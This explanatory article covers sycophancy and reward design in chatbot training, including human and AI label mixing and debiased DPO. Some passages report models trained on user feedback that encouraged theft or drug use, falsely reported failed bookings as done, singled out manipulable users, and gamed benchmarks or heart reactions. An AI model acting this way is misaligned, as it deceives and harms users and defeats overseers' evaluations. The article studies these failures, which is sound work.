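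Clicks may not fully explain the update's sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the late-March version to which the company reverted. Memory may also have contributed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Long but impersonal text lowered it slightly. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

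### Do users reward agreement?

The most direct evidence on clicks comes from Claude.ai, the chat service of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with the potential to disempower users in ways they would regret received thumbs-up at above-average rates. It also found that a preference model trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage such behaviour. A carefully built primary signal may therefore offer less protection than one would hope.

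Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the preference for agreement in three sets of human comparisons. They graded how much each answer validated the user, then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

| Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
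| Arena visitors | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak and partly justified, since agreeing with a correct claim is good. The second column is more worrying for anyone training on user feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a user's moral claim was wrong, ordinary users on an open website strongly preferred validation, while the annotators in the last row slightly preferred answers without it. However, Arena voters compare two answers, while someone giving a thumbs up or down in ChatGPT usually sees only one.

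In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training gets too much of the blame for sycophancy. They measured sycophancy in three openly documented models, using three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and the models had reached at least 92% of their later score before it began. These models learned from fixed datasets rather than live clicks, so the result doesn't rule out that clicks contributed to April's sudden change. The result is consistent with the complaint that earlier versions of ChatGPT were sycophantic too.

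### Training on simulated users

Researchers had evidence of the risk from a controlled experiment five months before the update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, to please users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated each conversation. The top sixteenth stood in for thumbs-up feedback and the bottom sixteenth for thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model on these examples with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single rated answers, and repeated the cycle with new conversations.

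Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. As a therapist, the model encouraged drug use or theft when the user wanted to hear it. As a booking assistant, it claimed that the booking had gone through when its tool had failed. It also talked users into risky actions they were unsure about and endorsed extreme political views.

Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from notes about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. It learned even faster in a variant where the only clue was the user's favourite colour. Harm of this kind would barely change an average over all users.

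The researchers then mixed preference data from HH-RLHF and a similar safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round. Even when these supplied up to 75% of the training examples, harmful behaviour fell only a little. This is probably because the safety data covered different prompts and so did not compete with the simulated users' labels in the therapy conversations. The added data did improve scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, which made a harmful model look safer on those tests.

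Filtering worked better, though unevenly. When an AI judge removed harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings. But it learned to talk users out of booking at all, and the judge often failed to remove those conversations.

In these deliberately unfavourable simulations, the booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting the harmful choice turns out well for the user. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

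### User reactions as a reward in live products

The closest comparison with real users and published reward weights is an experiment at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart emoji, using a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each model answered at least a million prompts from real users.

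| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column shows that the model learned to say goodbye early. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Hearts made up only 23% of the total weight in that run, but helpfulness still fell considerably. The main change in both models was a more cheerful tone. The smaller gain in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%.

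Han and colleagues found a second bias. Users rarely love a refusal, even a valid one, so the heart model scored valid refusals lower. Filtering the data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. *WildReward* (2026) analyzed 10,000 logged chatbot exchanges and also found users objecting to correct refusals. About 82% of the follow-up messages contained no feedback.

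Another Meta team relied less on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The team tried predictors of several user reactions but kept only two, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, which they used to select training examples. They regard using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

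Even so, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test of version 12. The reward model trained on user traffic had preferred that version to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but the one trained on internal conversations had preferred it only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and aim to keep win rates below 65%. OpenAI could have used a similar check, since a model that gains on clicks but loses on the primary signal should raise suspicion.

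### What OpenAI says it changed

Most of the changes OpenAI announced concern testing. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and planned an optional early test phase for some releases. For training, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could penalise flattery that people tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still a proxy and takes longer to measure.

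Shapira and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, which is to penalize a model for agreeing with false beliefs. They derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than its reference model. OpenAI did not say in either post whether it uses such a penalty or how much weight it now gives clicks.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its *GPT-5 system card* reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. Many users found GPT-5 cold and missed GPT-4o. Altman brought the old model back for paying customers, according to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). In October he promised a version that would behave more like GPT-4o for users who wanted that. The same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals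 included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

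## Hand-set mixing proportions in Llama 2 and RLAIF

A developer can set each source's influence by hand instead of letting the number of labels determine it. One way is to multiply the loss on every human comparison by a constant, k. Another is to fix the make-up of each training batch, the small group of examples the model learns from at each step, so that human comparisons always fill, say, two thirds of it.

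Suppose the long-answer example has 100 proxy labels for every human one. With a multiplier of k on the human labels, the model learns this rate for the long answer:

pooled rate = (0.4k + 70) / (k + 100)

The table assumes 1,000 human labels and 100,000 proxy labels. The pooled rate drops below one half only when k exceeds 200. At k = 200, the human labels hold two thirds of the total weight (200/300), which is the share the example requires at any ratio of human to proxy labels. The last column gives the standard error of the pooled rate, which is how far the rate would typically move if the developer collected fresh labels.

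| Multiplier | Human share of the weight | Pooled rate for the long answer | Policy's rate at τ = 0.1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69.7% | 99.98% | 0.1 points |
| 100 | 50% | 55% | 88% | 0.8 points |
| 200 | 67% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 points |
| 400 | 80% | 46% | 17% | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 91% | 42.7% | 5% | 1.4 points |

The standard error rises because the estimate gives more weight to the 1,000 labels and less to the 100,000. That increase is worth accepting here, since one point of noise matters far less than 30 points of bias. It may not be worthwhile when the bias is mild, and the best weight in theory depends on the size of the bias, which the developer doesn't know.

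A fixed batch share still works when the proxy dataset grows, but a multiplier may need to be raised. The multiplier has to exceed 2N/n, so if a developer chose 300 and then doubled the number of AI labels, the ranking would flip again. With a fixed share, the new proxy labels would only replace old ones in the proxy part of each batch.

### Repeating scarce labels or discarding plentiful ones

If human comparisons fill two thirds of every batch and there are only 1,000 of them, one pass through the 100,000 proxy comparisons uses 200,000 human ones, so each one repeats 200 times. Applying a multiplier to the human comparisons' weight avoids the repeats, but a random batch of 512 would contain only about five human comparisons. Those five would carry two thirds of the weight, so each update would depend heavily on which five were drawn.

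Reward models can overfit when trained repeatedly on the same data. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained its reward models for only one epoch, or one pass over the data, because longer training could lead to overfitting. *RLBFF* (2025) likewise limits Bradley–Terry reward models to one epoch. In *Command A* (2025), Cohere reports that performance collapsed in the second epoch. Some teams still train for two or three epochs.

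The developer could instead use each human comparison once and keep only 500 of the 100,000 proxy comparisons, which avoids repetition but wastes data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give some idea of the effect of discarding data. They trained a small language model in four rounds, each time collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions from a larger reward model in place of human labellers. They trained each new reward model on all the preference data so far, on equal samples from each round that kept the total size constant, or on only the latest round's data.

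Concatenation gave the best results, especially once the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. Equal sampling was only slightly better than using the latest round alone. The datasets were successive rounds labelled by the same source, not a proxy source and a human one, so the experiment cannot show how to balance sources that disagree. Because the rounds were equally large, both methods gave them equal shares and differed mainly in the amount of data, and less data made the reward model easier to exploit. A biased proxy's labels are less useful than these were, but discarding 99.5% of them probably still does substantial harm to the reward model.

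### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta used hand-set proportions even though it had plenty of its own comparisons. Its annotators supplied 1,418,091, each made by writing a prompt, choosing between two answers from different versions of the model, and marking how much better the chosen one was. Meta added about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, more than two thirds of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Only about 33,000 were synthetic, so Meta was mainly mixing its own annotators' comparisons with other people's.

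Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each and tried various mixes "after extensive experimentation":

| Reward model | Main data | Added data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | All of Meta's helpfulness comparisons | "Equal parts" sampled from Meta's safety data and the public datasets |
| Safety | All of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's public harmlessness data (90%) | Helpfulness comparisons from Meta and public datasets (10%) |

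The description of the helpfulness reward model's training mix is ambiguous, and Meta's helpfulness data may have made up half of it or a third. The purpose of the 10% helpfulness data in the safety reward model's mix is clearer. Both answers were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, so safety gave little basis for choosing between them, and the added helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on such pairs.

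The helpfulness and safety reward models each did best on their own subject. On helpfulness comparisons that annotators had marked as clear-cut, the helpfulness model picked the response annotators preferred 80.7% of the time, and the safety model did so 64.6% of the time. Meta suggests that training separate models made the task easier, because the tension between helpfulness and safety could interfere with a single model's learning.

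Meta had started with the public data only because its own annotations were not ready. It wanted a reward model for its own chat model's answers, and the public comparisons mostly involved text from elsewhere. It kept them because it saw no "negative transfer", meaning that the outside data did no harm, and thought they might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit. However, the discussion of the mix includes no scores for a model trained without the public data.

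The result is plausible even without the scores, because Stack Exchange posts and Meta's multi-turn conversations probably overlap too little for their labels to conflict much. Meta did drop outside data in the earlier stage, where the model learns to imitate written examples. It used 27,540 of its own examples instead of millions from third parties and reports notably better results.

### Human and AI labels together in RLAIF

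Meta's test used few AI labels. In 2022, Anthropic trained a chat assistant on a mix of human and AI preferences but did not compare the two kinds of feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared them in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, then tried combining them. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF replaces the human labels with an AI judge's.

The AI labels did surprisingly well on their own. The RLAIF and RLHF models both started from a model that Google had already fine-tuned on example summaries of Reddit posts. Human raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time and the RLHF model's 73% of the time, and they had no preference between the two when comparing them directly. However, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%).

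For the combined test, the researchers trained one reward model on both human and AI-labelled comparisons, then used it to train a new summarisation policy.

| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI labels, against the starting model | 71% | 61% |
| Human labels only, against the starting model | 74% | 67% |
| Human and AI labels, against human labels only | 48% | 46% |

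The AI labels brought no improvement. The difference between 71% and 74% was not statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that the labels did harm either. The gap is wider in the adjusted column, which estimates the results if the summaries were equally long. But the adjustment relies on a simple model of how length affects raters, which Lee and colleagues call imperfect.

This is weak evidence about scarce human labels, because human labels weren't scarce in the test. Human-only training already used the full human dataset, so there was little sampling error for the AI labels to reduce. It is also unclear which summaries the judge labelled. The description mentions newly generated summaries, but then describes the judge labelling the existing human preference dataset. If the judge mostly relabelled pairs that people had already compared, its labels could add little except its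 own biases.

Lee and colleagues suggest two set-ups they did not test. One is to collect far more AI labels than human ones, which is when count weighting does the most damage. The other is to train on AI feedback first and then collect human preferences on the resulting model's answers.

### Mixes disclosed since 2025

Cohere trained the reward model for Command A, its language model for businesses, in a similar order. The first stage used about 4 million "lower quality" comparisons relabelled by an ensemble of reward models. The second used about 350,000 high-quality comparisons, with labels based on the strength of human preferences, model ensembles, or fixed values for pairs Cohere considered settled. When an ensemble's label contradicted a human annotation, Cohere moved the comparison to the first stage.

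At most 8% of the labels therefore came from people, but those labels had more influence than their share suggests. The first stage used batches of 1,024 and the second used batches of 16, so the second made between five and six times as many updates, although each was smaller because the peak learning rate was less than a tenth as high. The high-quality data also came last, so no later training could overwrite its effect. Cohere chose two stages because of the collapse on repeated data, and it gives no score for training on everything at once in its account of the reward model.

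*EnGRICH* (2026) takes its mix from an earlier system. It trains on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 have written critiques derived from human ones and 48,000 have only a preference label. This 1:4 ratio is between comparisons with and without critiques, so it doesn't give the share of labels that came from people.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA combined two sets of human preferences with synthetic safety comparisons, but its description of the reward model does not give the share of each. NVIDIA built the synthetic pairs so that the right choice was known in advance. A safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one if the prompt is harmful, and a helpful answer is preferred to a needless refusal if the prompt is harmless. Because these labels apply an explicit criterion to a narrow subject, they are less likely to conflict with human preferences on other subjects. NVIDIA reused the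 data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

Little research could help a developer choose a better proportion. Lambert writes in his textbook that no studies have focused on the balance between human and AI feedback across broad sets of tasks. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* varies the human share from about 1% to 50%, but only for image generators and mainly to test a correction to the AI labels. Frankel and colleagues' ABC-Align adjusts the weight during training instead of fixing it.

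### When example weights stop working

Even a well-chosen multiplier may have less effect than calculated. Weights matter when a model can't fit every label, as in the long-answer example, where the same pair has conflicting labels. But most pairs in a real dataset appear once, with one label, and a large network can learn to fit them all, which leaves no errors to trade off against one another.

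In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this with image and text classifiers. In one experiment they trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The class weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the effect had almost disappeared. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. For models with the same class weights but different random starting points, the figure was 78%, so changing the class weights made no more difference than changing the starting point.

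The logistic loss explains much of this. When a model already scores the winner well above the loser, the loss on that comparison is roughly e⁻ᵍ, where g is the gap between the scores. Multiplying it by 200 gives

200 × e⁻ᵍ = e^−(g − 5.3)

so the weight acts like a handicap of 5.3 points on the gap. That is a lot when gaps are around 2, but long training keeps widening them, and a handicap of 5.3 hardly matters when they reach 500. In simple linear models, the boundary between the classes ends up depending on where the closest examples lie, regardless of their weights.

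L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, stops the gaps from growing without limit, and it preserved some of the effect in the experiments. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, but only in one type of network and for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, because it changed which examples the model had to fit.

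Later papers mostly accept the finding but dispute its cause. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a theory of the fading effect based on the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training is limited in length, weights can still affect how well a model generalises.

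*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, 2021) argues that weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. If the loss shrinks like a power of the gap g, the weights keep their effect however wide the gaps become. With a loss of 1/g, for example, a weight of 200 is equivalent to dividing the gap by 200. Losses of this kind restored the effect of the weights and improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy, the usual choice. The standard losses for Bradley–Terry reward models and DPO are logistic, so they have the exponential tail that causes the problem.

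None of these experiments used preference comparisons, and reward models usually stop training much earlier. Byrd and Lipton's text model, BERT, needed more than 100 epochs before its predictions settled under the most extreme weights, while developers typically fine-tune it for three or four. A multiplier should therefore still work in a single pass through the data. Heavy repetition is riskier, because the model may memorise the few human comparisons while the proxy labels are still new to it. A comparison's pull on the scores is its weight times one minus the probability the model assigns to its label. If the model assigns 99.9% to a human label, a comparison with a weight of 200 has a pull of 0.2, while an unweighted proxy comparison has a pull of 0.5 if the model is undecided about it.

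## Correcting AI labels with a small human sample in debiased DPO

Weighting can limit an AI judge's influence, but it doesn't correct the bias in the influence that remains. A developer who knew the size of the bias could subtract it. Measuring it requires a doubly labelled sample, in which each comparison has both a human label and an AI label. Adding the AI labels costs almost nothing, because the judge can label any pair that people have already compared.

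Suppose an AI judge favours the long answer in 70% of 50,000 pairs. People compare another 1,000 similar pairs and choose the long answer in 40% of them, while the judge chooses it in 71% of the same 1,000. The judge overstates the preference by 31 points, and residual correction subtracts this error from the large-sample figure:

corrected estimate = 70% − (71% − 40%) = 39%

Pooling all 51,000 labels would give 69%. In the corrected estimate, the 50,000 AI labels only lower the humans' 40% by one point, because the judge chose the long answer slightly less often in the 50,000 pairs than in the 1,000. The long answers were probably slightly better in the small sample, so people would have chosen them slightly less often in the large sample.

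### When the correction reduces noise

The correction removes the bias on average, but a sample of 1,000 measures the bias imprecisely. The variance of the corrected estimate is

(variance of judge's label minus human label) / n + (variance of judge's label) / N

More AI labels shrink only the second part, so the first part remains however many are added. It depends on how closely the judge's choices follow people's from pair to pair. A judge with a large but constant bias would be easy to correct, while one whose choices are unrelated to people's would add noise. The table gives the typical error in percentage points with 1,000 doubly labelled pairs and 50,000 AI labels, when people choose the long answer 40% of the time.

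| Judge | Human labels alone | Full correction | Partial correction, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees on 10% of pairs, always favouring the long answer | 1.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Disagrees on 31% of pairs, always favouring the long answer | 1.55 | 1.48 | 1.33 |
| Chooses the long answer 71% of the time, regardless of people's choices | 1.55 | 2.12 | 1.55 |

The judge in the example belongs in the second row if all its errors favour the long answer. Its 50,000 labels are then equivalent to about 100 extra human labels under full correction and about 360 with the best weight. In the third row, full correction is worse than ignoring the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition. When human labels are a small fraction of the data, full correction helps only if the covariance between the human and judge labels exceeds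 half the variance of the judge's labels. In the second row, the covariance is 0.116, just above half the variance, which is 0.103.

### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians solved this problem long before AI judges existed. They often had a rough prediction for everyone in a population but an accurate measurement for only a few people. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces the formula above to the difference estimator that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976. A later version, the generalised regression estimator, multiplies the predictions by a coefficient so that poor predictions count for less.

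*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to machine learning. Its method uses predictions from any model to produce valid confidence intervals, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. Mozer complains that the resulting literature does not fully acknowledge its roots in survey sampling, although the 2023 paper does identify its estimator of an average as the difference estimator. The paper's main addition was to extend the correction to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities that minimise a convex loss, which is relevant here because preference training also minimises a loss.

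Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, wrote the correction directly into the loss and added a tuning parameter λ:

corrected loss = human loss + λ × (AI loss on the large sample − AI loss on the human-labelled sample)

At λ = 1 the objective applies the full correction, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The objective is unbiased for any λ because the two AI losses have the same expected value. The method estimates from the data which λ gives the least noise. In the table's last column, the best λ is 0.78 in the first row, 0.55 in the second and 0 in the third.

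Song and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only if both samples come from the same population and the predictor was not trained on the labels that later correct it. A predictor trained on those labels would look more accurate on the human-labelled pairs than it is elsewhere, so the correction would be too small.

Mozer warns that subtracting an average bias can leave errors in subgroups. Suppose the judge overstates the preference for long answers by 51 points on casual questions and by 11 on technical ones, with equally many of each. Subtracting the average of 31 from both leaves the casual estimate 20 points too high and the technical one 20 too low. More human labels would make the average more precise but would not change either error. A developer who wants accurate estimates for each kind of question has to let the correction vary with the question.

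### The DB-DPO loss

Xia and colleagues apply the correction to DPO. In the version of their paper dated 2 December 2026 they call the method DB-DPO, for debiased DPO (earlier DDPO). Its loss has two parts:

DB-DPO loss = (1/N) Σ ℓ(AI-labelled pair, judge's label) − (1/n) Σ w × [ℓ(human-labelled pair, judge's label) − ℓ(same pair, human label)]

ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for one comparison. The first sum is what DPO would minimise if the judge's labels were true. The second sum uses the sample labelled by both humans and the judge to estimate how much the loss changes when the judge's label replaces the human one. The weight w adjusts for differences between the two sets of answers, and equals 1 when there are none.

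Let g be the first answer's score minus the second's, which DPO calculates from the policy's probabilities. If the human and the judge agree, the bracket is zero. If the judge chose the first answer and the human chose the second, subtracting the bracket adds g to the sum, so training pushes g down. If their choices are reversed, subtracting the bracket subtracts g from the sum, so training pushes g up. In both cases of disagreement, the correction pulls the model towards the human's choice.

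In the long-answer example, the judge's labels pull the model's probability for the long answer towards 70%, and the disagreements subtract 31 points, so the loss is lowest at 39%. At τ = 0.1, with a reference model that gives the two answers equal probability, the policy then produces the long answer 1.1% of the time, compared with 99.97% after pooling.

The correction enters the loss pair by pair, so it can also vary with features of the question. This addresses Mozer's subgroup problem to the extent that the human sample covers each kind of question. In ordinary DPO, a label's influence on training fades once the model fits it, but in DB-DPO this doesn't happen for pairs where the human and AI labels disagree. A flexible model could therefore lower the loss without limit by widening the reward gap between the two responses in those pairs. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards.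 In practice the developer has to rely on short training, and Xia and colleagues trained for one pass through the data.

### Why the correction needs a density ratio

The human-labelled answers often come from an existing dataset, while the AI-labelled answers come from the model being trained, so an estimate of the AI judge's bias from the first set may be wrong for the second. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's errors can cancel out on the pairs a developer uses for calibration and reappear when the mix of pairs changes.

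For instance, suppose the two answers differ greatly in length in 20% of the human-labelled pairs but in 60% of the AI-labelled ones. The judge overstates the preference for the longer answer by 50 points on such pairs and by 10 on the rest. The average bias is then 18 points on the human-labelled pairs but 34 on the AI-labelled ones. To correct for this, each human-labelled pair is weighted by a density ratio, which is how common that kind of pair is in the AI-labelled data relative to the human-labelled data. Pairs with a large length difference get a weight of 60/20 = 3 and the rest get 40/80 = 0.5, which brings the weighted average to 34 points.

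For text, Xia and colleagues define the weight through the probabilities of the two answers y₁ and y₂:

w = [π_AI(y₁) / π_H(y₁)] × [π_AI(y₂) / π_H(y₂)]

Here π_AI is the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers and π_H is the source of the human-labelled ones. The probabilities are conditional on the prompt, so this ratio cannot correct for a human sample that covers the wrong prompts.

π_H is unknown when people or a mixture of old models wrote the answers, so Xia and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and estimate the ratio from its predicted probabilities. They split the human sample in half and weight each half with the classifier trained on the other, so that no pair is weighted by a classifier trained on it. They then clip every weight to between 0.8 and 1.25 and rescale the weights to average 1.

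Clipping stops a few pairs from dominating the correction, but these limits are so tight that no pair can count more than about 1.6 times as much as another. In the length example, the estimated bias with clipped weights would be 21 points, much closer to the unweighted estimate of 18 than to the true 34.

### The algorithm and its error bound

A developer would run DB-DPO as follows:

1. Ask the judge to label all the AI-only pairs and all the pairs that people have labelled.
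2. Calculate or estimate the density ratio for each human-labelled pair.
3. Train the policy by gradient descent on the DB-DPO loss, starting from the reference model.

Xia and colleagues bound how much reward the resulting policy loses compared with the best one available. In the version of February 2026, the loss is at most of the order of

(1 / τc) × [√(v/N) + √(v × d/n) + √d × (error in the density ratio)]

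The first term in the bracket is sampling noise from the AI-labelled pairs, where v measures how complex the set of possible policies is. It is small when N is large. The second term is noise in the correction, where d is the probability that the human and the judge disagree on a pair. This term halves if the judge disagrees a quarter as often, or if there are four times as many human labels. The third term comes from estimating the density ratio and disappears if the developer knows the ratio. It also shrinks when disagreements are rare, because only disagreements enter the correction.

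The factor in front grows when the KL penalty τ is weak or when c is small. The constant c is a lower limit on the reference model's probabilities, and any particular paragraph of text has a tiny probability, so the factor is very large. The bound is therefore useful for seeing how the error changes with more data, but not for estimating its size. The December version adds a term for training that stops short of the lowest loss, but includes no result on how quickly training reaches it.

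The disagreement rate d also includes ordinary variation between people. If people choose the long answer 40% of the time and a perfectly calibrated judge chooses it at random at the same rate, the two disagree on 48% of comparisons. The bound is therefore most favorable on questions where people nearly always agree.

### DIPO and DIPO+

DB-DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which fails if, for example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xia and colleagues' second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), avoids this assumption. It builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims to maximise how often people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference model's, minus the usual KL penalty. This win rate is defined without converting choices into scores, so it exists even when preferences are circular.

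At each step, the current policy generates one answer to each prompt in a batch, and the reference model generates two. The judge estimates how often the policy's answer would win. DIPO then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs, weighted by how likely the current policy and the reference model are to produce those answers. It updates the policy by gradient ascent and repeats the process with new answers.

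DIPO handles errors in the weights better in theory. Its bound multiplies them by the judge's error, so a mistake in either the weights or the judge does little harm if the other is nearly right. The February version also proves that, when AI labels far outnumber human ones, DIPO estimates the win rate as precisely as any regular method can. That proof assumes the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow, so it doesn't cover a judge with a fixed bias.

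DIPO is demanding in practice because it needs new answers and new verdicts throughout training. Its weights should also change as the policy moves away from the human-labelled answers, but the experiments clip them to the same narrow range of 0.8 to 1.25. The December version's bound for DIPO includes the shortfall from imperfect optimisation, and Xia and colleagues do not claim that this shortfall is negligible for a neural network.

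DIPO+ gives the human labels more influence by adding a second estimate of the win rate that uses only those labels. In the February version, this second estimate has a weight of 1, which makes the sum roughly twice what PPI++ would give at λ = 0.5. Doubling the win-rate term without changing the KL penalty halves the penalty's relative strength. Some of DIPO+'s advantage over DIPO in that version's experiments, such as 77.6% against 71.7% on summaries, may therefore come from the weaker penalty.

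### Three judges with built-in biases

For the December version, Xia and colleagues built three judges with known faults. Each judge follows a fixed rule on some pairs and its own preference on the rest.

| Task | Preference prompts | Built-in bias | Agreement with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 5,000 | Position: picks the first review unless the judge finds one much more positive | 63.0% |
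| Summarising forum posts | 14,764 | Length: picks the longer summary if it is more than 4.5 words longer | 63.1% |
| Answering single questions | 12,478 | Self-preference: picks the answer that the judge itself would be clearly more likely to write | 67.1% |

The trained models were small, with 125 million parameters for reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks. About 20% of the labels came from the target source. The main baselines were ordinary DPO and IPO, each trained on the mixed labels and, separately, on entirely clean labels. The comparison also included a less compute-intensive version of IPO that learns from a fixed dataset.

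On summaries, DPO had a win rate of 71.8% with mixed labels and 81.6% with all clean labels. DB-DPO reached 74.6%, closing 29% of that gap. Fitted density ratios added only a small gain, which is unsurprising given how tightly the researchers clipped them.

Xia and colleagues also varied the share of target labels from 5% to 30%. On a dataset the size of the summarisation one, that would be about 740 to 4,430 labels. If the judge stays the same, sampling noise in the correction should be about 2.4 times as large at 5% as at 30%.

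The February version reported much larger improvements, using AI labels with a different kind of error. The researchers made most of these labels by randomly flipping 40% of the true labels. They also ran an experiment in which a small language model served as the judge and a larger one replaced the humans.

| Experiment | Mixed labels | DB-DPO | All clean labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
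| Summaries, random flips (February) | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge (February) | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |
| Summaries, length bias (December) | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% | 29% |

The experiments also differ in their evaluators and training settings, so the table can't isolate the effect of error type. But random flips at this rate do not reverse a preference. The December test is therefore closer to the problem DB-DPO is meant to solve, and its more modest result is the better guide.

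### Weak points in the evidence

The most important missing comparison is a model trained on the clean 20% alone. For summaries, that is roughly 2,950 labels, which might be enough to beat the mixed dataset when the judge is this biased. Without that baseline, the experiments show that correcting the AI labels is better than using them uncorrected, but not that using them is better than discarding them.

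The target labels are also artificial. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the "human" labels for summaries and dialogue, and a reward model supplied them for film reviews. Labels from a group of people would conflict in ways these don't, and that would make the correction noisier. Haiku 5.5 was also one of the evaluators, so a model that learned its preferences would score well with it whether or not people liked the results. The roles of "human" and "judge" were fairly arbitrary in the February version too, where Qwen3-30B stood in for the humans in one experiment and for the low-quality judge in another.

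The December confidence intervals omit variation between training runs. With 5,888 test posts, a win rate near 75% has a sampling margin of about 1.1 points either way, so the choice of test posts alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 2.8 points. Another run with a different random seed could still give a noticeably different gain. DIPO's results are less consistent, since it does not win under every judge. Even in the February tests on summaries, the cheaper, uncorrected version of IPO beat it by about 1.5 points.

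### The same correction for image models

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* supplies the missing baseline, though for text-to-image models. Its loss, DeDPO, uses the same residual correction but needs no density ratio, because the researchers chose the human-labelled pairs at random from the same pool. They used 1,250 human labels and 3,750 labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can judge images, and tested two versions of Stable Diffusion. The scores below come from PickScore, an automated predictor of human preference.

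| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

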